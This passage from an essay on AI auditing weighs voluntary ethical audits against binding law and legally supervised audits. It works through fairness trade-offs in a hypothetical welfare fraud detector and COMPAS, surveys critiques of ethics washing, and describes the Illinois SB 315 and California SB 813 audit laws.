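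The area of life explained only 6.4% of the variation in the priority participants gave to cases. This supports the argument that voluntary audits complement the law, because legislators define high-risk uses largely by area, while people's concerns evidently depend little on it. Participants did give higher priority to cases with higher stakes, as legislators also try to do.

The participants had blind spots too. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. Gender cases received the lowest priority overall, even when every character in a group behaved identically. A crowd can find concerns that an auditor would miss, but it can also accept a stereotype because it seems plausible. The study was also an audit by outsiders that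 no company commissioned, so it shows that there are concerns to find beyond the regulated uses, but not that companies would choose to look for them.

### A fraud detector that cannot be fair in every way

A numerical example best illustrates the claim that lawful options can embody conflicting values. Suppose a welfare office uses software to flag applicants for a fraud investigation. Group A and Group B each contain 1,000 applicants, with 500 fraudsters in Group A and 200 in Group B. These fraud rates are far higher than in real life, but they keep the arithmetic simple. In both groups, the software catches 80% of the fraudsters, and 80% of the people it flags are guilty. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally.

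The software flags 400 fraudsters and 100 honest people in Group A, and 160 fraudsters and 40 honest people in Group B, so one flag in five is wrong in both groups. However, Group A has only 500 honest people, while Group B has 800, so an honest person is four times as likely to face an investigation in Group A (20%) as in Group B (5%).

This is not a defect in the software's design. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities are tied together by an equation that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

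wrongful flag rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × catch rate

Here p is the share of the group that is guilty, and precision is the share of flagged people who are guilty. For Group A the equation gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For Group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If precision and the catch rate are the same in both groups but p differs, the wrongful flag rates have to differ as well. The welfare office can equalise them only by giving up something else:

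| Change | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise Group B's wrongful flag rate to 20% and keep catching 80% of its fraudsters | In Group B, the software flags 160 fraudsters and 160 honest people | 120 more honest people face an investigation, and half of the flags in Group B are wrong |
| Lower Group A's rate to 5% and keep precision at 80% | In Group A, the software flags 100 fraudsters and 25 honest people | 300 more fraudsters escape, and a fraudster in Group A is much less likely to be caught than one in Group B |
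| Lower Group A's rate to 5% and keep catching 80% of its fraudsters | In Group A, the software flags 400 fraudsters and 25 honest people | The office needs software that is more accurate for Group A, and a flag now means a 94% chance of guilt in Group A but 80% in Group B |

The same conflict caused a public argument in the United States over COMPAS, software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) reports that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested, the software rated 805 of 1,795 black defendants (44.9%) as higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). The news organisation ProPublica called this bias. The software's makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races. Both statements were true, because the overall rearrest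 rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

Long agrees with the makers of COMPAS about what to measure, but he does not conclude that using it is fair. He argues that equal wrongful flag rates have nothing to do with fairness as such, because the way to achieve them is to set different thresholds for different groups. In the welfare example, the office would have to investigate people in Group B on weaker evidence than people in Group A. He also imagines courts giving a cash benefit to people with high scores. Equalising the rates would then mean setting a higher bar for black defendants to receive the money.

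Chouldechova gives more weight to the consequences. If a high score brings a harsher penalty, people who would not have reoffended bear more of that penalty in the group with the higher overall reoffending rate. The two agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether fairness requires equal treatment for people with the same evidence against them or for people who are equally innocent.

Which error matters most may depend on the purpose of the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that missed cases may matter most when a test only triggers a second look, whereas for detention the priority is to avoid holding people who would not have offended. A fraud flag could resemble either, depending on whether the office makes a phone call or suspends payments. A law written for welfare software in general may not distinguish between the two.

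### What an audit can settle

An auditor can establish many of the facts in such a dispute. In the welfare example, the most important fact is whether there really are 500 fraudsters in Group A. If investigators have looked harder at that group in the past, the records will contain more of its fraud, and the difference behind the conflict may be smaller than it appears. Long makes a similar point about COMPAS, which is supposed to predict crime but can only learn from arrests.

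An auditor can also find out how much of the conflict is avoidable. If the welfare office improved its software until 95% of the flags in each group were correct, while still catching 80% of fraudsters, the wrongful flag rates would drop to about 4% and 1%. The ratio would still be four to one, but far fewer honest people would be flagged.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue more generally that the impossibility result matters less in practice than in theory, because few organisations need exact equality. They allowed error rates and precision to differ between groups by up to five percentage points, and found many combinations that passed as long as the groups' underlying rates were less than 20 points apart. The gap in the welfare example is 30 points. Their results on real data sets varied. In diabetes data where the rates for women and men differed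 by 45 points, they could satisfy all the criteria, but only when selecting between 5% and 10% of the people. For one Ukrainian school exam, they found no acceptable selection even though the gap was only 6.4 points. Their search used known outcomes to pick people, so it shows that a fair selection exists, but not that software could find it in advance. Even so, an auditor should check for such options before accepting a company's claim that it had to make a hard choice.

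No audit can certify that a system is fair in every respect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the data for two groups differ at all, software can satisfy every item on a finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another one. This is true even when the groups' underlying rates are equal. Adding well-chosen criteria does reduce the worst unfairness that can remain. The result applies equally to checklists written by legislators and by auditors, so it favors neither. An honest audit report should therefore name the criteria it used rather than simply call the system "fair".

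An audit also cannot decide which error is worse. Mökander and Floridi treat that as a political choice, which is a problem for their position because companies are not political bodies. Mökander and colleagues answer that organisations should be free to make justifiable trade-offs within the law, but they also ask European regulators for guidance on how to rank conflicting values. A voluntary audit has less to add as regulators provide more of that guidance.

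The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit has tried a different way of making these choices. According to the European AI Fund, it brings together experts and stakeholders in independent commissions that advise on specific cases. The commissions have advised against using an applicant's postcode or type of SIM card for risk profiling, because both can stand in for ethnicity. Leiden University's *Algoprudence* (2023) reports that the organisation presented norms for re-examining welfare recipients to the Dutch digitalisation minister in November 2023, after a controversy over a risk model that Rotterdam had used until 2021. The name "algoprudence" plays on jurisprudence, and the published advice can guide later cases in a similar way, although it isn't binding like a court ruling. This approach illustrates the complement argument well, since people outside the organisation weigh the values and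 give their reasons in public.

### How far the law already considers context

The complement argument is less convincing when it implies that binding law cannot deal with particular circumstances. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes between rules, whose content lawmakers fix before people act, and standards, whose content a judge or official works out afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, and what counts as excessive can depend on the weather and the traffic. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and enforce, because people have to predict what an official will decide. Kaplow concludes that rules suit situations that come up often and standards suit rare and varied ones.

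AI law contains many standards. The 2021 AI Act proposal, for instance, told companies to keep a system's logs for a period "appropriate" to its purpose. Mökander and colleagues criticized this as too vague because it did not specify how long was appropriate or who would decide. They have a point, but vagueness also allows a legal duty to fit circumstances that no legislator foresaw. An audit could help a company work out what a legal standard requires in its own case before a court does, a use that has little to do with going beyond the law.

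European law also requires organisations to assess individual cases. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. Where appropriate, the organisation must also seek the views of the people affected. The welfare office in the example would almost certainly need to carry out this assessment.

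Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for many high-risk systems. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must identify which groups the system is likely to affect in the specific context, what harm it could do to them, and how people will oversee it and handle complaints. They must then notify a public authority of the results.

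These duties cover much of what defenders of voluntary audits say the law leaves out, but they still leave some room for such audits. The organisation assesses itself, and the GDPR does not oblige it to publish what it finds. Article 27 does not apply to most private companies, or to everyday tasks like those in the crowd audit. Neither article specifies whether a welfare office should worry more about missed fraud or about wrongly accused applicants. So the law does require organisations to consider context, but it often lets them decide how to rank lawful aims.

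Amsterdam's experience suggests that careful assessment in advance has limits, whether or not the law requires it. The city developed Smart Check to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide, so the city combined a legal instrument with broader ethical ones. According to a project description from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city revised the algorithm after tests showed it was biased. Some bias, including against women, remained when the city tried the revised version on real applications, and the city abandoned the system.

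This can count as a success, since the city looked for bias, found it and stopped. But only a live trial showed that the revised version was still unfair, and real applicants bore that risk. The public also learned the details partly through a legal right, since the Rainforest Journalism Fund explains that the city gave journalists several versions of the algorithm and data on its results in response to a public records request. A private company would usually have no duty to answer such a request, so outsiders could examine its choices only as far as it allowed.

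### An objection from the capability approach

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, accept voluntary audits but object to checking a system against principles such as autonomy or justice. They point out that these principles are vague enough to allow ethics shopping, and that it is hard to know what part of an algorithm would count as evidence that it respects autonomy. Fairness metrics are more precise, but a company can adopt a convenient one without reflecting on what fairness requires.

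Ratti and Graves would judge a system by its effect on people's capabilities, a term from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for what a person is really able to do and be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the first could choose to eat. Whether a resource expands someone's capabilities depends on "conversion factors", such as their health, social norms and surroundings. A bicycle gives a person more freedom in the Netherlands than in a desert. The auditor would therefore mainly ask which conversion factors people need to benefit from the system, and whether its designers wrongly assumed that everyone has them.

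They apply this to an American health algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The algorithm used past healthcare spending to estimate how ill patients were, and it rated black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. It appeared to predict spending accurately, but spending is a good guide to illness only for people who can get healthcare, which depends on factors such as insurance, income and where they live. An auditor who asked about conversion factors would have had reason to question the choice of data before calculating any fairness metric.

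Ratti and Graves propose an audit with four steps. The developers document how they built the system, software searches the documents for passages that bear on conversion factors, and ethicists or social scientists analyse these passages. The auditors and developers then discuss possible changes to the design. Ratti and Graves give the example of an imaginary program that delivers meals to people with diabetes. Its designers might assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave, which would exclude people in insecure housing. They might also leave out scanned medical records because these contain more errors, and so exclude patients from poorer areas.

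The objection is stronger against principle-based audits than against voluntary auditing. Ratti and Graves place their own proposal, an internal audit, within soft ethics. Their method would also improve the audit of the fraud detector. The wrongful flag rates of 20% and 5% measure how often honest people come under suspicion, but not what happens to them afterwards. An applicant with savings and a lawyer may find an investigation only annoying, while one with neither may fall behind on the rent before clearing their name.

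The capability approach still requires choices, though. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities and holds that a government should secure a minimum level of each for everyone, but Ratti and Graves admit that this minimum is unclear. If the welfare office has a fixed budget, stricter checks may protect money for some claimants while delaying payments to others, and both groups need the money to live. Ratti and Graves tested their procedure only on an invented case, so it is unknown whether companies would change their products because of it.

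## The case for binding obligations instead of self-directed audits

Critics of self-directed audits seldom deny that the law leaves moral questions open, but they object to a company answering these questions itself and then choosing who checks its answers. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, complained that "ethics" had become a new name for industry self-regulation and an easy option for governments unable or unwilling to legislate. Critics who share his view want binding duties first. A company could still commission an ethical audit in addition to these duties, but not instead of them.

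### Ethics washing and audit washing

Ethics washing means using ethical language or procedures to look responsible, or to ward off regulation, without changing conduct. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) compares published definitions and finds that some depend on a company's intentions and others on its behaviour. It adopts a definition based on behaviour, because outsiders can observe it. Under this definition, a company with a sincere ethics team may still be ethics washing if nobody has to listen to the team. Bad behaviour alone does not count if the company makes no ethical claims. The paper's main example is an outside advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles. The members were unpaid and would have met four times a year, and Google's research teams were free to ignore their advice. Google dissolved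 the council after nine days, following protests about its membership.

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022), Goodman and Trehu describe a related problem, audit washing, in which a weak or narrow audit gives unearned assurance about a system. They think a bad audit can be worse than none because it draws attention away from the harm it was supposed to reduce. For instance, HireVue told customers that its hiring product had passed a civil rights audit, although the auditor, ORCAA, had examined only one use of it. Critics then questioned the audit's scope and ORCAA's independence.

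The philosopher and lawyer Elettra Bietti thinks some of this criticism goes too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she uses "ethics bashing" for the habit of treating moral philosophy as nothing more than ethics boards and corporate codes. She sees ethics as a way to work out which policies are better, which can just as well lead to the conclusion that self-regulation is a mistake. Her argument is a good answer to anyone who dismisses ethics altogether, but it gives little support to self-directed audits, because she does not claim that moral philosophy requires any self-regulatory scheme.

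Wagner does not dismiss ethics either. He sets six minimum conditions for taking an ethical scheme seriously:

1. It involves the relevant stakeholders early and regularly.
2. It provides for independent outside oversight.
3. It makes clear how and why people took each decision.
4. It has a stable list of standards and a plausible justification for choosing them.
5. It does not take the place of fundamental rights.
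6. It states how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens when the two conflict.

A voluntary audit could meet all six only if the company gave up much of the control that makes an audit self-directed.

### The company picks its own baseline

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why the choice of baseline matters. Terms like "fairness" are so open to interpretation that companies, governments and campaigners can all sign the same principle and discover their disagreement only when somebody has to apply it. Agreeing on a principle does not justify any particular way of applying it, so each step from principle to requirement needs its own defence. In a self-directed audit, the company takes those steps alone. Green (2021) similarly argues that the real dispute in technology ethics is over what "ethics" involves and who defines it, since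 hardly anyone opposes being ethical.

Making an audit compulsory does not help much if the company still sets the standard it is audited against. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles with a company over privacy violations, it often requires an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme. Goodman and Trehu point out that the assessor compares the company with its own goals rather than with an outside standard. Google submitted a compulsory assessment that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

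Some evidence also suggests that voluntary audits stay closer to what the law requires than their defenders hope. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) identified 438 people and 189 organisations connected to AI auditing and surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. About three-quarters of the auditors said they looked for unfairness beyond the groups that the law protects. But age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only protected categories that more than half said their audits covered. An executive at pymetrics, a hiring software company, said that its clients had no legal duty to test for effects on very small groups, and that the samples were often too small anyway.

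Defenders reply that a company's own baseline is better than none. Raji and colleagues, who designed the SMACTR internal audit, accept that corporate principles are often vague but think they can guide an audit until common standards exist. Other defenders add that a company has to publicly state and justify its definition of fairness, which gives outsiders something to criticise. This reply is reasonable where no public standard exists, but much less convincing where there is one and the company prefers its own.

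### Findings that nobody has to act on

In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report, published in July 2020, called the company's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all. Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, said that unless Facebook acted, the audit would be "a road map without a vehicle". Although the auditors were independent enough to criticize Facebook severely, they could not require it to adopt their proposals.

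AI auditors often cannot make organisations act on their findings. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the organisation never made. Of the 43 who answered questions about what they lacked, 65% could not get a commitment to fix problems by a set date, and 53% could not require changes before a system went live.

Outsiders seldom learn which recommendations a company has ignored. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and only four to results, and several cited confidentiality agreements with clients. Most respondents still agreed in principle that auditors should publish something. ORCAA's report on HireVue was available on HireVue's website when Goodman and Trehu wrote about it, but readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see it.

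These figures call for some caution. Some of the unused recommendations may have been bad, and professional AI auditors have an interest in saying that companies should listen to them. The sample was also small and mostly American. Still, some respondents were auditors employed by technology companies, who had little to gain from making their employers look negligent.

A defender of self-directed audits can answer that companies are able to bind themselves. Biddle and colleagues argue that an ethics office has real power if it helps the organisation deal with uncertainty, would be hard to replace, and is so central that removing it would seriously disrupt other work. An internal auditor who must approve every product launch might meet these conditions. Mittelstadt also cites research finding that merely having a code of conduct has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that a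 code can have an effect if the organisation enforces it and makes it part of its culture. Murphy herself wrote in 2021 that the Facebook audit had produced important, tangible results, though she thought the company's later crisis had overshadowed them.

But whoever grants this power can take it back. Biddle and colleagues note that several technology companies have advertised their ethics offices and later closed them. The researchers who proposed the seven criteria for ethical audits in 2021 concede much of the critics' point. They accept that companies may not act ethically without oversight, that imbalances of power may prevent repairs even after an audit has revealed a flaw, and that an audit is only as good as the institution behind it. They also suggest revoking the licences of both the auditor and the system's owner when a system fails, which no voluntary scheme could do alone.

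### People who suffer harm gain no right of redress

If an audit finds that a hiring tool wrongly rejected 200 applicants, the company may apologise and repair the tool, but the audit gives those applicants no right to compensation or a second interview. Wagner made this argument about the European Commission's 2018 plan to base ethical guidelines for AI on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Europeans already had these rights, so he asked why the Commission did not simply call for their implementation. As ethical guidelines, they became "potential" rights, which nobody could enforce in court. He suspected that the Commission would make the guidelines binding only after frequent and well-publicised violations.

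He also recalls a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed that the company behaved ethically. DeepMind had earlier received health data on 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that. Whether or not she was right, patients who objected needed data protection law, because they could not enforce a company's opinion of its own ethics.

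Mittelstadt compares software engineering with medicine. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. A professional body for software engineers can expel a member, but in most countries the member can keep working because the job requires no licence. Mittelstadt therefore suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with products such as facial recognition for the police.

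Audits can still help people use rights they already have. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observes that information from accountability measures can make it easier to bring cases. An applicant who suspects discrimination usually sees only a rejection email, whereas an audit might show how the AI tool treated thousands of people. But the audit helps only if the applicant can read it and a law gives them a claim.

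The second condition is a problem for some binding rules too. If only a regulator can enforce a duty, an injured person can complain to the regulator but cannot demand anything from the company. So the argument from redress supports only laws that give individuals a claim of their own.

### Private interests and public decisions

The critics also argue that some decisions do not belong to the company at all, even if its audits are perfectly honest. Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of making the patient well, even when they disagree. According to Mittelstadt, AI developers, their customers and the people whom a system judges may have no such common aim, and managers owe their first duty to shareholders. He argues that this makes ethical decisions competitive instead of cooperative. For example, a company that supplies a welfare office with fraud detection software may win more contracts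 if the software saves a lot of money, and lose very little if honest applicants have to wait for their benefits.

A company cannot be expected to weigh these interests impartially. An internal audit lead at a technology company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that firms would not give up billions of dollars because affected communities objected to a contract. In a later article with a co-author, Wagner traces this worry to the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who complained almost forty years earlier that people turned to ethics to gloss over conflicts of power. People outside a company cannot replace its ethics committee or appeal against its decisions. Parliaments and courts sometimes handle such conflicts badly, but voters can replace a government and litigants can appeal against a judgment.

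Mökander and Floridi already accept that an audit cannot decide which error is worse, and that courts should not lose power to private actors. They can reply that somebody has to choose a threshold when the software goes live, whether or not parliament has considered the matter. An audit at least makes that choice visible, so legislators may notice it. Mittelstadt partly agrees. He wants independent ethical auditing and detailed case studies inside companies, because general principles are too abstract to guide developers and someone has to build up precedents.

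Public institutions also depend on companies for knowledge. Defenders of ethical auditing warn that industry representatives may withhold what they know to get weaker standards, and this can happen as easily in drafting a law as in designing an audit. An accountable legislature still has the better claim to set the standards, but it may set them badly if it has never seen how the systems work.

### Comfort without safety

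Critics also worry that an audit can reassure people without protecting them. They call such an audit a "ritual of verification", a phrase from Michael Power's *The Audit Society*. The book describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment.

An auditor who visits a welfare office can quickly confirm that it has a fairness policy, a committee and a form that staff complete whenever they overrule the software. Finding out whether honest applicants are better off would take much longer. The office learns which documents the auditor wants and produces more of them. The next audit goes more smoothly, but applicants may be no safer, even if everyone involved is sincere.

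The survey of auditors partly supports this worry. Of the 46 who described what they examine, 74% said they assess real-world outcomes, which suggests that their audits are more than a ritual. But only about half check whether people have a way to report harm or appeal a decision. Around a third either did not know about systems for reporting harmful incidents or did not use them in their audits. While 41% called it critical to involve the people most at risk, just two respondents linked to a method that showed such involvement.

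In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discusses three weaknesses that critics found in his book *The Audit Society*. It concentrated on the United Kingdom, it did not explain how the effects of auditing persist and change, and it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", meaning that it picked cases where the effect had already appeared. The third weakness matters most here, because studying only audits that turned into rituals cannot show how many others worked. The book is therefore good evidence that auditing can produce empty comfort, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

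The argument also applies to audits that the law requires. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must assess the risks they create and hire an outside auditor every year. Goodman and Trehu note that the auditor need not assess those risks independently, and mainly checks that the platform assessed them and that its remedies fit its own findings. Critics who rely on Power therefore have a stronger case for duties about results, such as a ban on discriminatory outcomes, than for a duty to undergo an audit.

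### Why companies with the most to hide stay out

Even an excellent voluntary audit can only examine companies that agree to it. A simple model, offered purely as an illustration, shows why those companies are unlikely to be the ones that most need checking. Suppose that volunteering brings a company a reputational gain G, that the audit costs C, and that a bad finding would cost L in lost sales, repairs and lawsuits. The company thinks that the chance of a bad finding is p. It volunteers only if:

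G > C + (p × L)

The table uses invented figures for three companies. Each would gain $1 million from volunteering, pay $400,000 for the audit and lose $3 million after a bad finding.

| | Chance of a bad finding | Cost plus expected loss | Does it volunteer? | Expected penalty needed to change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-risk company** | 10% | $0.7 million | Yes | None |
| **Medium-risk company** | 30% | $1.3 million | No | More than $0.3 million |
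| **High-risk company** | 60% | $2.2 million | No | More than $1.2 million |

With these numbers, any company that thinks it has more than a 20% chance of a bad finding will decline a voluntary audit. A researcher who looked only at published audits would conclude that the industry was in good shape.

The auditors in the survey similarly ranked companies' unwillingness to undergo an audit and the cost of auditing as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees blamed fear of legal liability. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that company lawyers would block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". In the model, an audit raises L by giving the company knowledge that a court could later hold against it.

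If companies can keep the results secret, L falls and more of them may agree to an audit. But they will tend to publish good results and withhold bad ones, so the public is no better informed than before. High participation can therefore make self-directed audits look successful even while the worst systems remain hidden.

A legal duty to undergo an audit changes a company's decision only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is large enough. A $2 million fine with a 5% chance of detection is an expected penalty of $100,000, which is too small to make either of the two reluctant companies comply. At a 75% chance of detection, the expected penalty rises to $1.5 million, and both would comply. Even that might not be enough, because a company earns less credit for an audit that everyone has to undergo. If the reputational gain disappeared, the high-risk company would save $2.2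 million by refusing, which is more than the expected penalty, so it would risk the fine.

An audit law's scope matters as much as the size of its fines. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) notes that New York City's audit law for hiring tools, which the city has also enforced weakly, appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

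Defenders of voluntary audits respond to the model by arguing that customers will become suspicious of companies that don't publish. Once the low-risk company publishes a good audit, customers will think less of the other two. The medium-risk company then has a reason to publish, if only to avoid being mistaken for the worst. When it does, the high-risk company is the only one left, and customers can infer that it is the riskiest. Economists call this process unravelling, and if it worked perfectly, no law would be needed to make companies disclose what they know.

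Customers can press companies into voluntary audits only if they know that an audit was possible, can understand the result and can go elsewhere. Welfare applicants cannot take their claims to a rival office, and job applicants may not know that software rejected them. A journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that algorithms do the most harm where they are least visible. Customers also learn little from a company's silence when audits are expensive or rare, because an honest company may have skipped one to save money. In the survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. O'Neil said in her interview that reputational risk was the only leverage available and that it worked only "sometimes".

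Outsiders could make silence riskier for companies by testing the systems themselves, but companies influence whether that testing happens. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots, fully protected outside researchers who evaluated its models. Many had policies that discouraged such work.

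Legislators could also try to reduce L by shielding companies from legal liability for what their internal audits uncover, a proposal Goodman and Trehu mention. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, California's SB 813 would similarly have protected AI developers from certain lawsuits if they met the standards of an approved private body. The bill failed in 2026. Such a shield would probably persuade more companies to look for problems, but an injured person could lose the right to sue, which critics consider a main reason to prefer binding law.

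## The case for audits that the law requires or supervises

Voluntary audits bring in specialists who understand the systems, but a company with something to hide can decline. Binding duties reach every company they cover, but a regulator may lack the staff to check whether companies comply. Under the third position, a public authority decides that an audit must happen, or who may carry one out, and specialists do the auditing.

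A government can require companies to undergo audits, regulate the auditors, or do both. In 2026, Illinois required audits but did not license auditors, and California set out to regulate auditors while leaving audits voluntary.

### Why use private auditors at all

Brundage and colleagues begin by arguing that transparency has limits, because many details that bear on the safety of frontier AI are legitimately confidential and only experts can interpret them. For example, a company that published exactly how it stops its model from helping with a chemical weapon might help somebody get around the safeguard. An auditor can read the details under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusion.

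The company's own staff could also read them, but they face pressure to narrow the scope of a safety review or approve a product early so that it launches on time. Government experts don't have this conflict of interest. However, Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments, which may lack the necessary expertise, staff and speed. They prefer a mixture of commercial and non-profit auditors, who would work with several developers and could spread good practice among them. But they also report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed, which suggests that governments can do technical work too.

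They also explain that if only some developers undergo audits, the responsible ones bear the cost and the public remains exposed to the weakest. None of the eight next steps in their summary is a general legal duty to undergo an audit, although this reasoning seems to support one. They would instead bring companies in through government purchasing and insurance. A developer that wanted to sell to a health service or a defence ministry would have to pass an audit first, and insurers could use the results to decide whether to cover it.

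These incentives might work well on companies that need public contracts or insurance. They would have less effect on developers that sell mostly to consumers or are rich enough to bear their own losses. A legal duty would cover those developers too.

### An auditor of auditors

A mandatory audit does little good if the auditor is careless. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body would also be a non-profit, but the government would have the final say over its standards. The body could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation.

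The design tries to combine legitimacy with speed, which seldom go together. Government approval would give the standards legitimacy, while a body outside the civil service might revise them as quickly as the technology changes. But revisions would be much slower if officials took a year to approve each one, and approval would add little legitimacy if officials approved everything. The proposal also includes an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialities. AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for studies of the quality of the audits and auditors, and the public could read the results.

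Some supporters of auditing put more trust in reputation. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, argues that a single fraud can destroy an auditing firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example supports the case for an overseer at least as well, because Andersen approved the accounts even though it had a great reputation to lose.

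### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of a "large frontier developer". This means a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Operations used for later fine-tuning count toward the total.

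From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it protects the model from theft and how it handles risks from using the model internally. The yearly audits start on the same date, or 90 days after the company first qualifies if that is later. They work as follows:

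1. The developer hires an outside auditor with demonstrated competence. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and recommends improvements. The report also assesses the developer's internal controls and describes the audit's methods and evidence. The lead auditor signs it.
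4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.
5. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. Violations include failing to have the audit done, failing to publish a required document and making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can also be penalised for breaking its own framework, which gives the audit legal backing that most ethical audits lack.

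Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before staff use it, but skips the test for one model. The auditor would have to describe the lapse and the developer's reason for it, and the attorney general could then sue. If the developer had promised a much weaker test, the same conduct might have passed. The developer can also weaken the framework later without state approval, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

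*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes the Act as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. That is a fair description of the aim, but how far the audits achieve it will depend on the auditor. The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but as late as September 2026 the field had no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. The Act also does not specify a level of assurance, so a review lasting a few weeks and an investigation lasting many months might both qualify.

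The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue at which the duty begins, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost. A developer that considered only the money might skip its first audit, but everyone would notice the missing report. In terms of the earlier model of why companies volunteer, the penalty is low and the chance of detection is close to 100%. A superficial audit is a bigger risk than a missing one, since it would satisfy most readers and cost less than a thorough one.

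The developer can also redact the public version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general and the agency receive the same redacted version, and the Act gives them no express right to demand the full one. The Act also gives people harmed by a model no right to sue under it, so it doesn't satisfy critics who want individual redress, though it leaves harmed people's rights under other laws intact.

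*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. The audit requirement in that standard comes only from Illinois, since, as Levi and colleagues note, California and New York require transparency and incident reports but not an independent audit.

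### What California and Virginia require

California's two laws of September 2026 impose duties on auditors and on a state agency, but not on AI developers.

On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an amended SB 813 that no longer included the protection from lawsuits first offered to developers. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how an auditor can apply to become an "independent verification organisation". Applicants must show their qualifications and describe their proposed methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance because of a conflict of interest, poor records or a misleading report. Each approved organisation will report on its methods and funding every year.

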